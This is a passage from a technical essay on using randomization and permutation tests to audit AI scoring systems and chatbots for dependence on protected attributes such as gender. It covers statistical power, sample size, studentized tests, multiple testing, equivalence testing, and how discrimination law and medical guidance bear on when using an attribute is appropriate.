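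The bound overstates how many units are needed to detect weak effects. If an effect halves everywhere, the gain falls to a quarter of its size, and the bound rises to sixteen times as many units. A comparison of averages would need only four times as many. A test based on the error difference probably also needs closer to four times as many, because $M_0$ and $M_1$ make nearly the same errors when an effect is weak, and the shared errors cancel.

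Theorem 2 requires many assumptions that the test's validity does not. The units must be independent, with a separate coin toss for each, and no unit's attribute may affect another's output. Outputs must stay within a fixed limit. The models must find the best fit to their training data, which Guo and colleagues admit is hard to verify for neural networks. The models also must not be so flexible that they can fit pure noise even in large samples. If these assumptions fail, the p-value is still valid but the bound no longer applies. For example, 400 scores from 40 templates may contain much less information than 400 independent scores.

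Another condition rules out badly chosen models. Suppose every CV scores 6 under a man's name and 5 under a woman's. $M_1$ ignores the rest of the CV and has no constant term, so it has to predict 0 for every man. With the real names, it predicts 0 and 5, and its mean squared error is 18. With re-drawn names, it predicts 0 and about 5.5, and its error falls to about 15.4. Because the error is higher with the real names, the test misses an effect that is obvious from the averages. Adding a constant term fixes this.

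### Effects that vary and effects that don't

The natural competitor is the residual test, which compares the average residuals from $M_0$ for women's and men's names. Let $h(X)$ be the effect of the attribute on a unit with other inputs $X$, and let $\pi$ be the share of units with the attribute. If $M_1$ can represent how the effect varies, the gains are

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = \pi(1-\pi)\,E\big[h(X)^2\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{residual}} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\big(E[h(X)]\big)^2.$$

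With equal numbers of women's and men's names, the best prediction without the name lies halfway between a CV's two expected scores. It misses each by $h/2$, which adds $h^2/4$ to the squared error. $M_1$ can remove all of this added error by using the name, while the residual test can remove only the part that comes from the average effect.

Suppose women's names raise half the scores by 1 and lower the rest by 1. The gain is 0.25 for the full test and 0 for the residual test. If women's names instead raise every score by 0.2, both gains are 0.01, so the more complex full test has no advantage by this measure.

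In practice it can be at a disadvantage, because $M_1$ has to learn from the data that the effect is constant. A rough calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose the CVs are for ten equally common jobs, half have women's names, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 after accounting for the other inputs. One test looks only at the average effect, while another allows a separate effect for each job, much as a flexible $M_1$ would. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold, standard large-sample formulas give these numbers of calls:

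| Effect of a woman's name | Test of the average effect | Test with an effect for each job |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 in every job | 785 | 1,620 |
| +1 in one job, none in the other nine | 3,200 | 650 |
| +0.5 in five jobs, −0.5 in the other five | No number is enough | 260 |

Allowing for a different effect in each of the ten jobs doubles the number of queries needed to detect an effect that is the same in every job, but cuts the number needed to detect an effect in a single job by about four-fifths. A random forest doesn't work exactly like ten separate averages, so these numbers are only a guide.

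An auditor who doesn't know which kind of effect to expect can run both tests, each at a threshold of 2.5 percent. This keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5 percent. The test of the average effect needs about 21 percent more calls at this stricter threshold.

The two gain formulas compare bounds, not the tests' actual power. Guo and colleagues also conclude that when effects vary, the full test's probability of missing them is exponentially smaller than the residual test's. Their argument uses an assumption about the tails of the two statistics that they acknowledge is hard to verify. It also relies on an inequality that doesn't support the conclusion. The inequality gives a lower limit for the ratio of the full test's miss rate to the residual test's, which caps the full test's advantage but doesn't prove that it has one. The advantage is clear when effects cancel out completely,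 because the residual test then can't detect them. For milder variation, the evidence has to come from simulations.

### Power in simulations

Guo and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 units and two known characteristics per unit. The effect averaged $\tau$ but ranged from $-9\tau$ to $11\tau$ depending on one of the characteristics. They computed the error difference with random forests, with linear models that let the effect vary with the characteristics, and with linear models that did not. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of nine values of $\tau$. Random forests had the largest average error difference and the highest power whenever there was an effect.

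This setting suited random forests because the effect changed abruptly where the characteristic crossed zero and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A language model's scores may well be noisier, and they may depend on a name in a simpler way.

In another set of simulations, with 200 units, the effect was the same for everyone. Linear methods had the highest power when the outcome depended linearly on the characteristics, and the error difference with random forests did best when the outcome followed a step or a wave. The competing tests adjusted for the characteristics with linear models or not at all. A residual test that used a random forest could have adjusted for the steps and waves too, so this result doesn't contradict the equal gains for constant effects.

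Yu, Hutson and Ma (2024), in *Machine Learning Assisted Adjustment Boosts Efficiency of Exact Inference*, studied such a test for clinical trials. They train one random forest to predict patients' outcomes without using the treatment as an input, then run a standard test on the residuals. Each prediction comes from trees that did not train on that patient. Otherwise, the forest could memorise the outcomes, including the treatment effect, and leave little of that effect in the residuals.

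In one simulation with mostly nonlinear relationships, their test reached 80 percent power with about 170 patients, while the other tests needed about 80 more patients. When the relationships were linear and strong, linear adjustment had about 7 percentage points more power. Neither paper compares the forest-based residual test with the full error difference in its simulations, so it's unclear how much power an auditor would gain by retraining $M_1$ thousands of times.

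### Choosing the number of queries

Theorem 2 also leads to a formula for the sample size. For 80 percent power, the auditor sets an explicit version of the bound to 0.2 and solves for $n$:

$$4R\left(2k\,e^{-nL^2/(32kB^2)} + e^{-(k-1)nL^2/(128kB^2)}\right) = 0.2.$$

$R$ is the number of re-draws, $L$ is the gain minus an allowance for the models' flexibility, and $B$ is a limit on the squared error for any unit. Guo and colleagues suggest running a pilot study, then using its error difference as $L$ and the larger of its two cross-validation errors as $B$. They also suggest dropping $R$, because including it makes the answer far too cautious.

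In the worked example, $L$ is 4.98, $B$ is 9.98 and $k$ is 10, which gives about 7,770 units. Yet the treatment halves the prediction error. If it did so through a constant shift, the two groups' averages would be two standard deviations apart, and an ordinary t-test would need only about a dozen units for 80 percent power.

The formula requires so many units because it comes from worst-case inequalities. The suggested shortcuts also remove its guarantee, since $B$ should be the largest possible squared error and the pilot study gives an average. Keeping $R = 999$ in the formula would more than double the number of units required.

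Simulation is a better way to choose the sample size. The auditor collects scores for perhaps 100 CVs, adds the smallest effect that would matter, and draws simulated datasets of various sizes from the result. Running the test on each dataset shows how often it detects the effect. With 99 re-draws, ten folds and 200 simulated datasets, each sample size requires 200,000 fits of $M_1$ but no new queries.

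### Cheaper ways to compute a p-value

With 999 re-drawn lists and ten folds, the test fits $M_1$ 10,000 times, including the fits on the real list, and $M_0$ ten times. On one processor, this takes about 17 minutes if each fit takes a tenth of a second, and about a week if each takes a minute.

Zheng and Zhang are right to object to the computing time that refitting takes if $M_1$ is a large neural network, but the small models that most audits need are quick to refit. Guo and colleagues report that each figure in their paper took about 15 hours with 16 processors, but a figure covers thousands of simulated experiments. If they used no other processors, each experiment in the simulation with 100 units took less than two minutes of processor time, including 100 re-draws for each of the three types of model.

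The easiest way to reduce the number of re-draws is to stop early. With 999 re-draws and $U$ set to 1, the p-value can't be 0.05 or less once 50 re-drawn statistics have exceeded the real one. Stopping at that point doesn't change the decision, and the auditor loses only the exact value of a non-significant p-value. If the attribute has no effect, the test needs about 200 re-draws on average, but a test that rejects still needs all 999.

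The auditor should not stop as soon as the p-value looks small enough, because this raises the false positive rate. An auditor who checks the p-value after 19 re-draws and again after 39, and rejects if either value is 0.05 or less, has a false positive rate of about 6.2 percent. More checks would raise it further.

Sample splitting reduces the work much more, because the auditor trains $M_1$ only once. But it also reduces power, and the result depends on how the data happened to be split.

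Analysts can repeat the split many times so that the result depends less on any one random split, but this brings back much of the computation. Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"*, examined a method that splits the data 250 times to estimate how treatment effects vary. It took about 40 times as much computing as their own method, which divides the data into folds once. The repeated-splitting method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value nearly 100 percent of the time, so they were wider than necessary. However, the intervals from Imai and Li's method rely on a large sample, which a randomization test does not need.

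Zheng and Zhang's method avoids both refitting and splitting, but it requires several outputs from each unit. An auditor could use it by opening several hundred chatbot accounts, asking for advice on each one once a week for five weeks, and randomly choosing, for each account, the week in which to reveal the user's gender.

The method estimates the effect without looking at these assignments by assuming either that the effect and the amount of noise stay the same over time, or that the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the next. A chatbot with memory might violate both assumptions. The p-value would still be valid, because the model never used the real assignments, but the test could lose power.

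In their simulations with 300 to 700 units, this method had more power than a difference in averages, a residual test and a test that split the data in half. The simulated effects favoured this method because about 4 percent of units had an effect of 3.5 and the rest had an effect of −0.1, which made the average effect only about 0.04 but the average squared effect about 0.5. The simulations did not include the full refitting test, so they don't show how much power the method gives up compared with that test.

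Comparing the error difference with a normal distribution would avoid the re-draws, but it has the same problem as the t-test on the folds. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) cites Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution.

### Paired differences and classifiers

When the auditor can send each CV under both names, it is hard to find a more powerful test for a constant effect than one based on the average difference within pairs. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.2 to every score, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and three-quarters of their variance comes from differences between CVs. If each CV gets one name and the auditor ignores the other inputs, a test needs about 785 calls for 80 percent power. If $M_0$ predicted the differences between CVs perfectly,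 the residual test would need 196. A paired test also needs 196 calls, or 98 pairs, but it needs no prediction model because each CV serves as its own baseline.

The paired average still misses effects that cancel out. If the auditor suspects in advance that nurses and finance managers get opposite effects, they can square the average difference for each job and add the results. Swapping names within pairs gives a valid p-value for this statistic too. The error difference is more useful when there are many possible patterns and no good reason to expect a particular one.

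Repeated runs can matter more than the choice of statistic. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) planted artificial defences in recorded attacks on AI agents by making some attacks fail in every run of one group. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a randomization test with six runs per group detected a planted effect of 3 percentage points every time and an effect of 2 points 74.5 percent of the time. McNemar's test, with one run per group, detected the 3-point effect 29.5 percent of the time and the 2-point effect 12.8 percent of the time. Because the randomization test had six times as many runs, these results don't show that it is the better test for the same data.

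Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed a classifier-based test like the one in AdFisher. They considered two groups whose normally distributed measurements differ only in their averages, trained a linear classifier on half the data and tested its accuracy on the other half. The test's power improves with the sample size at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. For weak effects and a fixed number of measurements per unit, their formulas imply that the test needs $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5, times as many observations as the best possible test.

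*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) derives a larger ratio from the same work, at least $2\pi$ (about 6.3), for cases where the number of measurements grows in proportion to the sample size. In the paper's own simulations, with 40 observations and 23 measurements, tests for a difference in averages generally had more power than tests of classification accuracy, especially for moderate effects.

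One reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure. With 40 observations, it can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so many shuffled lists tie with the real one. Accuracy also doesn't reward a classifier for being confident when it is right. Squared error changes smoothly, so the error difference avoids this coarseness, but $M_1$ still has to learn a pattern before the test can use it.

These comparisons used differences in averages, which the competing tests are designed to detect. In the simulation by Ludwig and colleagues where only the spread changed, the classifier-based test did far better than the test of averages.

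### When the result is not significant

Suppose a woman's name adds 0.2 to scores with a standard deviation of 1. A test of the average effect with 100 calls detects this effect only about 17 percent of the time. An auditor who gets a p-value of 0.4 and reports that scores don't depend on names may therefore have sent too few queries. A test based on the error difference can also miss an effect because $M_1$ can't represent it, or because the scoring rule discards the part of the output that changed.

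Other tests based on cross-validation can have very low power. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) examined 14 comparisons of learning algorithms in which a reference analysis had found a significant difference. Tests based on a single cross-validation run with 20 splits had zero power in nine of these comparisons. In eleven, power did not exceed 10 percent with any number of splits from 2 to 20. The amount of data limited the power, so adding folds to a small audit is unlikely to help.

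To conclude that any effect is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test, like the ones Vohra and Ravikiran used. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin. The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the data and justify the choice, for example by showing that a shift of 0.1 points would rarely change who gets an interview.

A randomization test can serve as an equivalence test if the effect is the same for every unit. To test whether a woman's name adds exactly 0.1 to every score, the auditor subtracts 0.1 from each score under a woman's name. If the hypothesis is true, the adjusted scores no longer depend on the names, so the auditor can re-draw the names as usual. Yu and colleagues use the same adjustment to test for an effect of any chosen size. For an equivalence test, the auditor subtracts 0.1 to check whether the average effect is significantly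 below 0.1, then adds 0.1 instead to check whether it is significantly above −0.1. Both one-sided tests must reject at the 5 percent threshold.

If names have no effect on the scores and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs about 3,400 calls for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect lies within 0.1 of zero.

A whole-number score also can't rise by exactly 0.1, so on a 1-to-10 scale the auditor has to treat 0.1 as an average effect and rely on a large-sample approximation. A system that adds a point for nurses and subtracts one for finance managers could pass, because its average effect is zero. Guo and colleagues offer a test of whether an effect is constant, which repeats the adjustment for many possible effect sizes and keeps the largest p-value. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is constant, for the same reasons as before.

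The auditor could instead run a separate equivalence test for each job. With ten jobs, that would take at least 34,000 calls, and more to have a good chance of passing all ten tests.

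## Does a significant result show how large or how unfair the dependence is?

When the test rejects the sharp null for randomly assigned names, the auditor learns that the names changed some outputs. The p-value doesn't show how many outputs changed, or by how much. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.01 points to every score, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. With a million calls, a test of the average effect would typically give a p-value below one in a million, although a hundredth of a point would rarely decide who gets an interview.

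Some statisticians therefore see little point in testing the sharp null. Jerzy Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic" in 1935 (quoted in Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021, *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*), and John Tukey held that the effects of any two treatments always differ in some decimal place (cited by Ritzwoller and colleagues). This objection is weaker for software, because a vendor can make the effect of a name exactly zero by deleting the names before the model reads the CVs. But if a language model reads the name, an effect of exactly zero is unlikely, so the auditor should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) builds this decision into the test by comparing a disparity with a tolerance instead of zero.

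### From an error difference to points on the scale

Guo and colleagues suggest dividing the error difference by the variance of the outputs. The result estimates the total Sobol index, which is the share of the variance that comes from the attribute, alone or in combination with other inputs. For the eight CVs in the earlier example, the error difference is 1.28 and the variance is 4, so the estimate is 0.32.

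A small index can hide a sizeable effect because it is measured in squared units. If $T$ is the error difference and $\pi$ is the share of CVs with women's names, the auditor can convert it back to points:

$$\text{typical effect} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

The typical effect is the square root of the average squared effect, so positive and negative effects don't cancel. When half the CVs have women's names, an index of 0.01 corresponds to a typical effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

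For the eight CVs, the formula gives 2.26 points, but the gap between the two averages was 3. The error difference is too low because $M_1$ learned from only three scores per group. *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024) derives the size of this bias for models of treatment effects, and the same algebra applies to models of outputs. On average, the error difference equals the true importance, plus the error from $M_0$'s imperfect fit, minus the error from $M_1$'s. In the simulations in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), this kind of comparison gave irrelevant inputs a nonzero average importance.

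The re-drawn labels offer a correction. Across all 70 labellings of the eight CVs, the error difference averages −1.00, so a useless input raises $M_1$'s error by an average of 1.00 in this dataset. The difference under the real labels is 2.28 above that average, which corresponds to a typical effect of 3.02 points. This correction is only approximate, because $M_1$ may fit better or worse when there is a real pattern to learn.

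The auditor also has to interpret the index carefully if the system's outputs are random. The formula that Guo and colleagues print, $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, would equal 1 for a system that ignored its input and returned random scores, even though the names had no effect. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) excludes this noise by defining the index using the average output for each input. The error difference also excludes it, because the noise cancels.

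*Disentangled Feature Importance* also points out that squared error responds only to changes in the average. Suppose a system gives every CV a 6 under a woman's name, and a 4 or an 8 with equal probability under a man's. The name affects the score, but the best prediction is 6 for everyone, so the index is zero. An auditor who suspects such an effect can have the models predict the squared score as well.

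### Which group gains?

The error difference doesn't show the direction of the dependence, so the auditor also needs the residual test. They can report the average residual for women's names minus the average for men's, with a confidence interval. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also keeps the sign of each disparity, because it treats identifying the favoured group as essential to an audit.

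Caughey and colleagues prove that when a one-sided randomization test rejects the sharp null, it also rejects the hypothesis that no unit benefits, provided that the statistic always moves in the right direction when outcomes improve, as a difference in averages does. For the eight CVs, the one-sided p-value of 0.029 is therefore evidence that a woman's name raised the score of at least one CV, though a positive average doesn't mean that every CV gains.

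The auditor can also put a lower limit on the largest effect by subtracting a constant $c$ from every score under a woman's name and repeating the test. For the eight CVs, the p-value stays at 2/70 for every $c$ from 0 up to just below 1, and rises to 5/70, or 0.071, at $c = 1$. So with at least 95 percent confidence, some CV gained at least one point. If the system's scores vary from call to call, this gain includes the chance difference between two calls, so the auditor should average several calls per CV first.

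A further extension estimates how many units benefit or suffer. Caughey and colleagues apply it to a study of benzene and chromosome damage in 20 exposed people and 20 similar unexposed people, treating exposure as if it were random within this matched sample. They find with 90 percent confidence that benzene harms at least 15 of the 40, and that it raises the share of damaged cells by at least five percentage points in at least 9 of the 40. An auditor could make similar statements about the share of CVs whose scores depend on the name. The method uses the ranks of the outcomes, and it can give extra weight to the highest ranks to detect large effects on a few units.

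### Is the effect the same for every input?

Suppose a woman's name adds two points for nurses and nothing for finance managers. The average gain is one point if the two jobs are equally common, but no applicant gains exactly one point. Guo and colleagues' heterogeneity test checks whether a single number can describe the effect:

1. Choose a possible effect, $\tau_0$, and subtract it from every score under a woman's name.
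2. Run Procedure 1 on the adjusted scores and record the p-value.
3. Repeat this for many values of $\tau_0$ and keep the largest p-value.

If the effect is constant, one of these subtractions removes it, and the adjusted scores no longer depend on the names. The auditor doesn't know which subtraction that is, but keeping the largest p-value makes the test valid anyway. In the example, subtracting 1 leaves nurses with a gain of 1 and finance managers with a loss of 1, while subtracting 2 leaves finance managers with a loss of 2. No single subtraction removes the dependence for both jobs, so with enough data the test rejects.

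Trying 50 values of $\tau_0$ with 199 re-draws and ten folds takes about 100,000 fits of $M_1$, but no extra queries. The auditor can shorten the search by first computing a 99 percent confidence interval for the effect, trying only values inside it, and adding 0.01 to the largest p-value.

Guo and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 units and five characteristics. When the effect varied linearly with the characteristics, linear models had more power than random forests. When it varied in steps, random forests had the most power of all the methods compared. One competing test, which compares the variances of the two groups, had no power at one setting because the varying effects left the variance unchanged.

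A rejection doesn't always mean that the system treats jobs differently, because the limits of the scale can also cause variation. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, a CV that already scores 10 can't gain a point. The auditor should therefore look at the signed differences for each job and score range before explaining the variation.

### Equal error rates need a different test

The sharp null isn't equivalent to equal error rates. As in the earlier shortlist example, a scorer can ignore names and still overlook more good women than good men. A scorer that adds 0.1 points for women's names violates the sharp null, but its error rates stay the same if the addition never changes who reaches the shortlist.

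An auditor who wants to compare error rates in a log has to test a weak null, and simply shuffling the labels can give the wrong answer. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, demonstrated this with a simulation. They created two groups of 200 people. The correct answer was yes for 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and the classifier was right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of case in both groups. The false negative rate, the share of true yeses that the classifier misses, was therefore 10 percent in each group. Over 10,000 simulations, tests at the 5 percent threshold rejected this true hypothesis at the following rates:

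| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Plain permutation test | 12.16% |
| Basic bootstrap, which resamples people from each group | 10.78% |
| Studentized permutation test | 4.86% |

The plain test fails because the false negative rate depends only on the true yeses. Group A has about 160 of them and group B about 40, so the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{160} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{40}} \approx 0.053.$$

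After a shuffle, each group has about 100 true yeses, and the standard deviation falls to 0.042, so the shuffles understate how much the difference varies.

Studentizing means dividing a statistic by an estimate of its own standard deviation. With $m_A$ and $m_B$ true yeses and observed false negative rates $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$, the studentized statistic is

$$S = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)/m_A + \hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)/m_B}}.$$

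The auditor recomputes the numerator and the denominator for every shuffle. A gap of 9 percentage points is about 2.1 standard deviations by the shuffled figure, which would be significant, but only 1.7 by the correct one. If the error rates are equal, $S$ has nearly the same distribution for real and shuffled labels in large samples, even if the groups differ in other ways. If the groups don't differ at all, the test is exact in samples of any size.

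DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling labels separately among the true yeses and the true noes. In their simulation, this would keep 160 true yeses in group A and 40 in group B, and so remove the problem. But this method requires that the true yeses in the two groups have the same features, which may not hold for real applicants.

Tests of averages have a related problem. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that a plain permutation test of equal averages rejects too often when the smaller group has the larger variance. In the most extreme cases it almost always rejects, and nearly half the time it is wrong about which group has the higher average. They illustrate the milder form with the log earnings of 50,742 Americans, shifted so that men and women had the same average. In samples of 100 people with unequal numbers of men and women, the plain test could reject too often, while the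 studentized test's rejection rate stayed close to 5 percent. Equal group sizes solve the problem for averages but not for error rates, as in the example with two groups of 200.

The error difference is hard to studentize because one round of cross-validation doesn't give a reliable estimate of its variance. To test a weak null, the auditor should instead use a studentized difference in averages or error rates.

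### What went wrong in FairTest

DiCiccio and colleagues compared their studentized test with FairTest, an open-source auditing package that shuffled labels to test whether a model's errors were correlated with a protected attribute. Each simulation had 2,000 people, with an attribute such as rescaled age spread evenly between 0 and 1. The errors were equally likely to be positive or negative but were much larger for people with low values of the attribute, so they depended on the attribute without being correlated with it. FairTest wrongly rejected the hypothesis of no correlation in 75 percent of simulations, and the studentized test did so in 4 percent.

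A few very large errors explain FairTest's result. They belong to people with values close to 0, at the edge of the range, so they affect the correlation strongly. A shuffle usually gives those errors to people nearer the middle, where they affect it less. The real correlation therefore looks extreme compared with the shuffled ones.

Although the errors did depend on the attribute, FairTest does not reliably detect this kind of dependence. In a second simulation with a different attribute distribution, the errors again depended on the attribute, but FairTest rejected only 1 percent of the time. The studentized test rejected 5 percent of the time, so it had no real power against this dependence either, because correlation is a poor statistic for detecting differences in spread.

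DiCiccio and colleagues then used two real datasets. COMPAS is software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and its dataset has 6,167 records of defendants. The Adult dataset has 48,842 records, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The researchers trained their own logistic regressions on these data without using gender or race, so the results don't describe the COMPAS software. They compared true and false positive rates for men and women at different score cutoffs for a positive prediction.

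At the lowest and highest thresholds the gaps were zero, because the models gave everyone the same answer. In between, the size of the gap and whether it was significant depended on the threshold and the error rate being compared. Larger samples let the test detect smaller gaps. The models never received gender as an input, so any gap had to come from other inputs or from differences between the groups.

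### Many attributes, outputs and subgroups

An auditor who tests four attributes on five outputs runs 20 tests. If the attributes have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

Holm's method keeps this chance at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose an audit of a CV scorer tests four attributes:

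| Attribute | p-value | Threshold | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Gender | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Ethnicity | 0.020 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Yes |
| Disability | 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | No |

The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0125 and would reject the null hypothesis only for age. If the p-value for gender had been 0.018, Holm's method would have stopped there, and neither gender nor ethnicity would have counted as significant.

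The auditor needs enough re-draws to reach these thresholds. With 199 re-draws and $U$ set to 1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, but 20 tests require a p-value of 0.0025 or less at the first step. Reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 re-draws.

Holm's method can be too strict when the outputs are closely related. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe an alternative, the closure method. Suppose the auditor records a score, whether the system refused, and the length of each reply. To conclude that gender affects the score, the auditor needs four tests to be significant at the 5 percent threshold: the score alone, the score with refusal, the score with length, and all three together. The error difference suits these joint tests because the auditor can rescale the prediction errors for several outputs so that no single output dominates, then add them up.

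Even one fairness criterion may need several tests. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests equalized odds by comparing true and false positive rates separately, each at a significance threshold of 0.025. It finds a significant violation in every model it tests.

More recent methods handle many subgroups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, divided 6,781 people in the COMPAS data into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. Their method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, to 10 percent in large samples. This is less strict than Holm's method, but they consider it reasonable because a wrong flag does less harm than a wrong assurance of fairness.

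Small subgroups may have too few people for any test. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a standard large-sample test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. They also calculate how large a group must be before a disparity can be significant. For example, if a system turns down 90 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them turned down, for significant evidence that the system disadvantages it.

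Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, criticise permutation tests for assuming identical distributions across groups and for taking too much computing time. Studentizing largely resolves the first problem in large samples, but it can add to the computing time. Their method avoids resampling and was several orders of magnitude faster than the bootstrap in their experiments. In the COMPAS data, it flagged African-American men under 25 for a higher rate of positive predictions. But they also issue a "certificate of fairness" when the test doesn't reject, which could happen just because the audit has too few records.

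### Direct use and unequal outcomes in law

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A randomization test with assigned names is relevant mainly to disparate treatment. It can provide evidence that the name changed the output, but a court would also consider whether the output affected a decision and, in many cases, whether the employer intended to discriminate.

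Disparate impact is about outcomes for real applicants. An auditor can't measure those outcomes by assigning names to CVs at random, because random assignment gives women's and men's names equally good CVs on average. In the invented logs from the first section, the scorer ignores gender. But if the higher score leads to an interview, the women's selection rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths benchmark. The employer could still defend the experience requirement as necessary for the job.

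New York City began enforcing a bias-audit law for automated hiring tools in July 2023. The required audits report impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that return scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. A federal executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to employment law in 1991.

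A small disparity in selection rates can have a lower p-value than a large one. If an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio of the rates is 0.6, but a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 0.32. If it selects 49,000 of 100,000 women and 50,000 of 100,000 men, the ratio is 0.98 and the p-value is below 0.0001. Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates, but the rule uses their ratio. Rates of 5 and 10 percent differ by only 0.05, but their ratio is 0.5, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

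Equal selection rates don't rule out unequal treatment either, because opposite effects in different jobs can cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports experiments in which equal rates wrongly suggested that a model complied. The researchers tested whether a classifier could predict the protected attribute from how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. This revealed the unequal treatment and the inputs responsible for it.

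### When is using an attribute appropriate?

On one view, any dependence on a protected attribute is objectionable. Applicants are entitled to have employers judge them on their own qualifications, and a group average is weak evidence about any individual. Even a small effect can matter if many employers use the same system, because the same people then lose out repeatedly. An unexplained effect may also be a sign that the system behaves worse in situations the auditor didn't test.

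On another view, the dependence is unfair if there is no good reason for it. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration cut the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women from 10 to 5 milligrams, because women's bodies clear it more slowly. A medical chatbot that ignored sex would recommend too high a dose for some women. Similarly, few people would object if a chatbot answered a 12-year-old's question about alcohol differently from an adult's.

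Accuracy is a more contested reason. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed it because men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring gender would make the predictions less accurate. Someone who holds the stricter view could reply that a man should not face a harsher sentence because of what other men have done.

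Doctors have also changed their minds about when an attribute belongs in a formula. A widely used equation estimated kidney function to be about 16 percent higher for Black patients than for other patients with the same age, sex and blood test result. Critics argued that this could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and in 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

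When there is an accepted reason for a difference, the auditor can test whether the chatbot departs from that difference. Suppose the guidance for otherwise identical patients is 10 milligrams for men and 5 for women. The auditor randomly assigns the patient's sex in each query, adds 5 milligrams to every dose the chatbot recommends for a woman, and runs the randomization test on the adjusted doses. If the chatbot follows the guidance exactly, the adjusted doses don't depend on sex. A rejection would mean that the chatbot departs from the recommended difference for at least some patients, and the signed average would show whether women tend to get too much or too little relative to men.
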